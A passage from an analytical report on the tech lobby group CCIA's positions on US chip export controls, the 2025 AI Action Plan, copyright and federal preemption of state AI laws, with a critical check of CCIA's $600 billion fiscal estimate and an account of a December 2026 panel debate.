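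The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under embargo. Senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December. Landau argued that the GAIN AI Act would make chips for training AI scarcer and more expensive. It is unclear why this would happen in the short run, because American developers would get priority. The argument makes more sense if lost foreign sales would lead chipmakers to invest less in production, but Landau did not say this explicitly.

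The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of exported chips. Landau made the same complaint about supply and cost. In December 2025 CCIA (2025) went further, opposing hardware for "continuous location tracking" and remote "kill switches" and arguing that foreign customers would distrust such chips and buy elsewhere. Having a chip occasionally confirm which country it is in would be less intrusive than continuous tracking. It would also weaken the argument for caps, since officials who can find smuggled chips have less reason to limit legal sales. CCIA would have had a stronger case against caps if it had supported some form of occasional location check.

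### What CCIA wanted instead

CCIA made its December objection in comments on the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes American AI abroad. Delsol, who signed the comments, wanted the programme to reach well beyond traditional allies and named Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates among the places to prioritise. Delsol argued that rivals would otherwise fill the demand, and the five associations had made a similar argument a year earlier.

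On security, CCIA recommended checks on the riskiest buyers and quick, predictable licensing for everyone else, including companies moving chips between their own sites. It asked the government to fund BIS properly and to rely on existing tools such as the programme for approved operators. The diffusion rule had also used that programme, so CCIA was in effect asking for part of Biden's system without the caps. Delsol called compute thresholds "inaccurate proxies" when foreign governments based obligations on them, but had raised no objection in October 2024 to the American threshold of 10^26 operations.

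The Commerce Department then invited companies to propose complete packages of AI technology for officials to promote, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). BIS also loosened its controls on China in January 2026, when it began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X there case by case, according to the think tank IFP, which cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s. IFP estimated that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both need the same scarce memory. The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase supply at all, but it again raises the conflict over scarce chips.

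### The November 2026 rule

BIS tightened its policy again with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that it removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The interim rule also introduced by regulation much of what Landau had opposed in the Remote Access bill.

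Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, and BIS applies it to the combined total of data centres that work as one system. The requirement also applies if an operator begins serving such customers after the chips arrive. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the closing of a loophole that he said China had used "for years".

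BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Delsol had recommended two of these countries as priority markets eleven months earlier. But buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so Amazon and Google can still equip their own data centres in the five countries. The rule has no country caps and focuses on particular customers, so it is closer to CCIA's stated preferences than Biden's was, although cloud companies will lose some Chinese business because of it.

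McHale's objection to process also applies to this rule. Biden's officials gave companies four months to comply. This rule took effect on publication, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve large customers from embargoed countries have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence.

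## Trump's AI Action Plan and the campaign for one national standard

Much of the domestic AI regulation that CCIA's members faced came from state legislatures. In March 2025 CCIA asked the Trump administration for a single national approach.

The request was part of CCIA's answer to a public consultation. Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. They also had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American "global AI dominance".

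OSTP, the White House science office, collected suggestions through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), published on 6 February. Anyone could send up to 15 pages on any AI topic by 15 March. In the notice, officials blamed Biden's order for "burdensome government requirements", so they had already decided to deregulate and were asking how. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme that ran the consultation, posted 10,068 responses.

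### CCIA's six priorities and the plan

CCIA filed on the last day and listed its six priorities in a press release (CCIA, 2025). The White House published the plan on 23 July, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reprints it.

| CCIA's priority | What the Action Plan contained |
|---|---|
| Enough AI infrastructure | Faster permits for data centres, federal land to build them on, a stronger electricity grid |
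| Balanced export controls and trade policy | A programme to sell American AI abroad, but also tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and possible checks on where chips are |
| One national approach to AI | Pressure on states through federal funding, but no proposal to override their laws |
| Access to data, including fair use | More public scientific and federal data, but nothing on copyright |
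| Privacy rules that do not stifle AI | Privacy safeguards for government-backed data, but no general privacy law |
| Protection for open-source AI | Support for open models, with developers free to decide what to release |

The plan came closest to CCIA's wishes on infrastructure and open models, but this overlap is weak evidence of CCIA's influence. Officials had listed data centres, energy, open-source development and export controls as topics before CCIA wrote. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) compared companies' submissions and found that many others wanted the same things.

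CCIA got much less on copyright and state law, where the president has little power to act alone. A senior official told ABC News that copyright was before the courts and beyond the scope of executive action. Overriding state law with federal law, known as preemption, normally requires an act of Congress. On 1 July the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

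Three weeks after that vote, Trump's AI Action Plan said that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". But it called for agencies awarding AI-related funds to consider each state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules might make that funding less effective. Losing a grant would not void a state's law, so companies would still have to obey it.

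Joshua Landau welcomed the plan on CCIA's behalf that day. In CCIA (2025), Landau praised its instructions to "remove barriers to AI infrastructure in the U.S." and to AI exports, its support for open-source models and its work on AI security. Landau mentioned privacy only as one of the interests that competitive American companies would help safeguard, and did not mention copyright or a single national approach. Nor did Landau address the plan's most political demand, that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which like CCIA represents Google, liked much of the plan but was less cautious about a companion order on "woke" AI. Its spokesman told Axios (2025) that "politics are infecting the discussion".

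### Why CCIA rejected a federal floor

One of the plan's first instructions led to OSTP's September 2025 request, which Landau answered with warnings about three chip bills. With no harmful regulation in force to report, Landau also used the filing, *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, to object to the growing number of state laws. CCIA had tracked more than 1,100 state AI bills in the past session, and nearly 200 had passed. Landau argued that the number of different laws did more harm than any one of them, because each new legal regime raises developers' costs and makes it harder for new companies to enter the market.

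Landau's most detailed example was California, whose privacy regulator had considered requiring a risk assessment for all AI training. The regulator dropped that proposal, the part that worried CCIA most, without any action by Congress, and required assessments only for systems that make significant decisions about consumers. Landau called this "more reasonable" but still thought the new right to opt out of such automated decisions was disruptive.

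CCIA wanted the administration to work with Congress on at least partial preemption, and insisted that preemption be complete in whatever areas it covered. Suppose Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 15 days and one state required reports within three. The three-day deadline would stand in that state if the federal rule were only a floor, but the 15-day deadline would apply everywhere if the rule were also a ceiling. Landau warned that a floor without a ceiling would end in the same "regulatory morass" that supporters of preemption want to avoid.

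Landau was right that a floor does not guarantee uniform rules, but differences between state laws matter more when obeying one law means breaking another. Landau gave no example of AI laws that conflict in this way. A company can meet 50 different reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest one, although this lets the strictest state set its policy.

The filing also proposed an "ISO 9000 for Regulation", named after a set of industrial quality standards, under which agencies would regularly check whether existing rules were achieving their goals. Landau accepted that a rule with large benefits should survive even if it slowed AI a little. Broad preemption would override state laws without this kind of review.

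### Would paying for training data be "crippling"?

Landau wanted the government to defend existing copyright law. Fair use permits some copying without a licence, and AI companies were arguing in court that it covers training models on copyrighted works. Landau considered fair use essential because copyright protects every email, tweet and video as soon as somebody makes it. Landau quoted Trump, who had said at the plan's launch that paying for everything a model learns from is "not doable".

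Landau argued that buying a licence for each work would impose "crippling financial burdens" on developers, and that even a fee of a tenth of a cent per work would cost "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars". Landau thought developers needed "billions if not trillions" of works. At $0.001 each, a billion works would cost $1 million and a trillion would cost $1 billion, so the total could fall below or above the filing's range.

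None of these sums would cripple CCIA's largest members, which have together invested more than $100 billion in research and development, according to the filing. Licences for a trillion works would cost 1% of that, and licences for a billion works 0.001%. A start-up might find the $1 million for a billion works but not the $1 billion for a trillion. A fee of ten cents per work could cripple any company, since a trillion works would then cost $100 billion, but Landau did not argue that developers would face such a fee.

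Landau argued more convincingly that rights holders are hard to find. Some authors are impossible to identify, and others died without a clear heir. If developers needed permission for every work, they would have to leave these works out, however much they were willing to pay. A statutory licence, which lets anyone use a work for a fee set by law, would remove the need for permission, but somebody would still have to work out whom to pay. A person with 5,000 posts online would be owed $5, and Landau was probably right that administrative costs would use up the money.

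These problems hardly apply to a publisher with a catalogue of books and a rights department. Landau's argument therefore supports an exception for untraceable or trivial works better than it supports free use of all works.

In the accompanying release (CCIA, 2025), Landau also warned against liabilities "so disproportionate that investors and innovators will be afraid" to enter the market. "Crippling" describes that risk better, because US courts can award damages for each infringed work that far exceed a tenth of a cent.

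### The $600 billion estimate

By mid-November 2025, House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report by the Center for American Progress. On 28 November Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He suggested in CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) that the money could pay for a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen. CFO Dive and S&P Global (2025) reported the $600 billion figure.

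Wagener expected $39 billion of the savings to come from cheaper contracts. The government spends about $1.3 trillion a decade on professional services such as consulting and accounting. He assumed that preemption would raise AI adoption in the firms providing these services by 20%, and that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. Multiplying the two gives 3%, or $39 billion of that spending.

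The multiplication is right only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. According to CCIA (2026), about two in five adults already use generative AI at work. If the same is true of these firms, a 20% increase means only eight more workers in every 100, and the saving falls to about $16 billion.

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this part of the estimate has a much bigger flaw because Wagener credited preemption with AI's whole effect on the economy. He started from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will make GDP 1.5% higher by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He then worked out the extra GDP for each year, took 17.3% of it as federal revenue, and added up the results.

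Wagener's calculation makes sense only if AI would add nothing to GDP by 2035 without preemption, but he wrote only that adoption would slow and that "most" of the benefits would arrive after the ten-year period. If preemption were responsible for a tenth of AI's effect, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. Wagener gave no evidence for that or any other share, and he subtracted nothing for harms that state laws might have prevented. He called his figure conservative because he had used the lowest of four forecasts of AI's effect, but that does not show how much of the effect depends on preemption.

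Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener had estimated the savings at up to $269 billion, including $204 billion in tax revenue. The tax figure nearly tripled by November, even though he had more than halved the growth he assumed AI would add each year. It rose because he now let each year's growth build on the last, which is the correct method, whereas in May he had counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP in each of ten years. In both estimates, he attributed AI's whole effect to preemption.

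Wagener's count of state laws also differs from Landau's. He used figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures, which listed 1,134 bills and 131 new laws in 2025, while Landau's "nearly 200" came from CCIA's own tracking. The conference had last updated its list on 10 July, so later laws were missing, and the two organizations may define an AI law differently. Neither number measures how many of the laws conflict. Wagener predicted that states would keep passing laws, "each conflicting with one or more other states' laws", but gave no example of two existing laws that conflict.

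### From Trump's December order to the FRONTIER Act

Congress did not preempt state AI laws in 2025, and Trump tried to act without Congress. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund, Broadband Breakfast reported. The task force must persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal law, but without a federal AI statute there is little federal law for state AI laws to conflict with.

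The administration also pressured state legislators. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then ousted a sitting state senator.

On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to preempt state laws that work against the national AI strategy, except general consumer protection laws and those protecting children. The White House again left copyright to the courts, but said it believes training on copyrighted material is legal. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems" in EPIC's *White House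 AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026).

Schruers responded for CCIA that the framework "underscores the urgency of advancing U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to work closely with industry experts on "appropriately tailored and forward-looking" rules. He did not mention state laws or preemption. His warning that overly restrictive rules might face a legal challenge applies to federal rules as much as to state ones.

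CCIA meanwhile kept opposing state bills one at a time. In May its state policy manager, Kyle Sepe, asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". Lamont signed it.

The next attempt in Congress was a bipartisan draft bill that two House members released in June. It would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

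On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. It would have pre-empted far less state law than CCIA wanted, leaving in place most state rules on matters such as deepfakes or automated hiring. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the bill.

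On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that replaced the ceiling on state laws with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. Landau had rejected that arrangement a year earlier.

### Schruers on the panel of 1 December 2026

Schruers discussed preemption with Butler and Fiefia at a conference in Washington on 1 December. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), all three agreed that AI needs more oversight. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective", and that what mattered was whether the country had a "harmonized national approach". This position is more flexible than the one in Landau's filing, and it leaves open whether CCIA could accept a strict enough federal floor.

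Schruers also gave an example of the kind of conflict that Landau and Wagener had not identified. Some rules require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they may collect or keep for that purpose. This conflict arises in online safety law, so the FRONTIER Act would not resolve it. Schruers also worried that states would define AI products differently. He argued that inconsistent rules would cost smaller businesses the most and might drive some services out of certain states.

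Butler wanted Congress to pass a national law that matched the strongest state protections. His group has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Ordinary conflict preemption would deal with direct clashes, because federal law prevails when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, even if Congress has not written a preemption clause.

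Butler's proposal would probably make state laws more alike, because states would have less reason to go further than Congress. But conflict preemption does not settle clashes between two states. If Utah and California defined a chatbot differently and Congress did not define it, a company would still have to follow both definitions. The harmonised standard Schruers proposes could be as strict as the strictest state's or weaker than any of them. That choice matters more to the public than whether the rules are identical, but Schruers does not distinguish between the two outcomes when he asks about harmonisation.

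Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" and wanted them to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He would leave the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His own bill would make AI companies publish their safety protocols and report incidents, and would protect whistleblowers. Those rules seem to be at least partly a federal matter under that division. His defence is that states stepped in because Congress had not acted. He also objected to barring state action for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

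The panel also discussed whether to require independent audits. Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering it and looking for ways to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers replied that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure, and suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. This is consistent with what CCIA told NIST in 2024 about the lack of good benchmarks. But even without better tests of the models, an auditor could check whether a company had published its safety protocols and reported its incidents, as Fiefia's bill would require. Fiefia plans to reintroduce the bill in Utah's next session.
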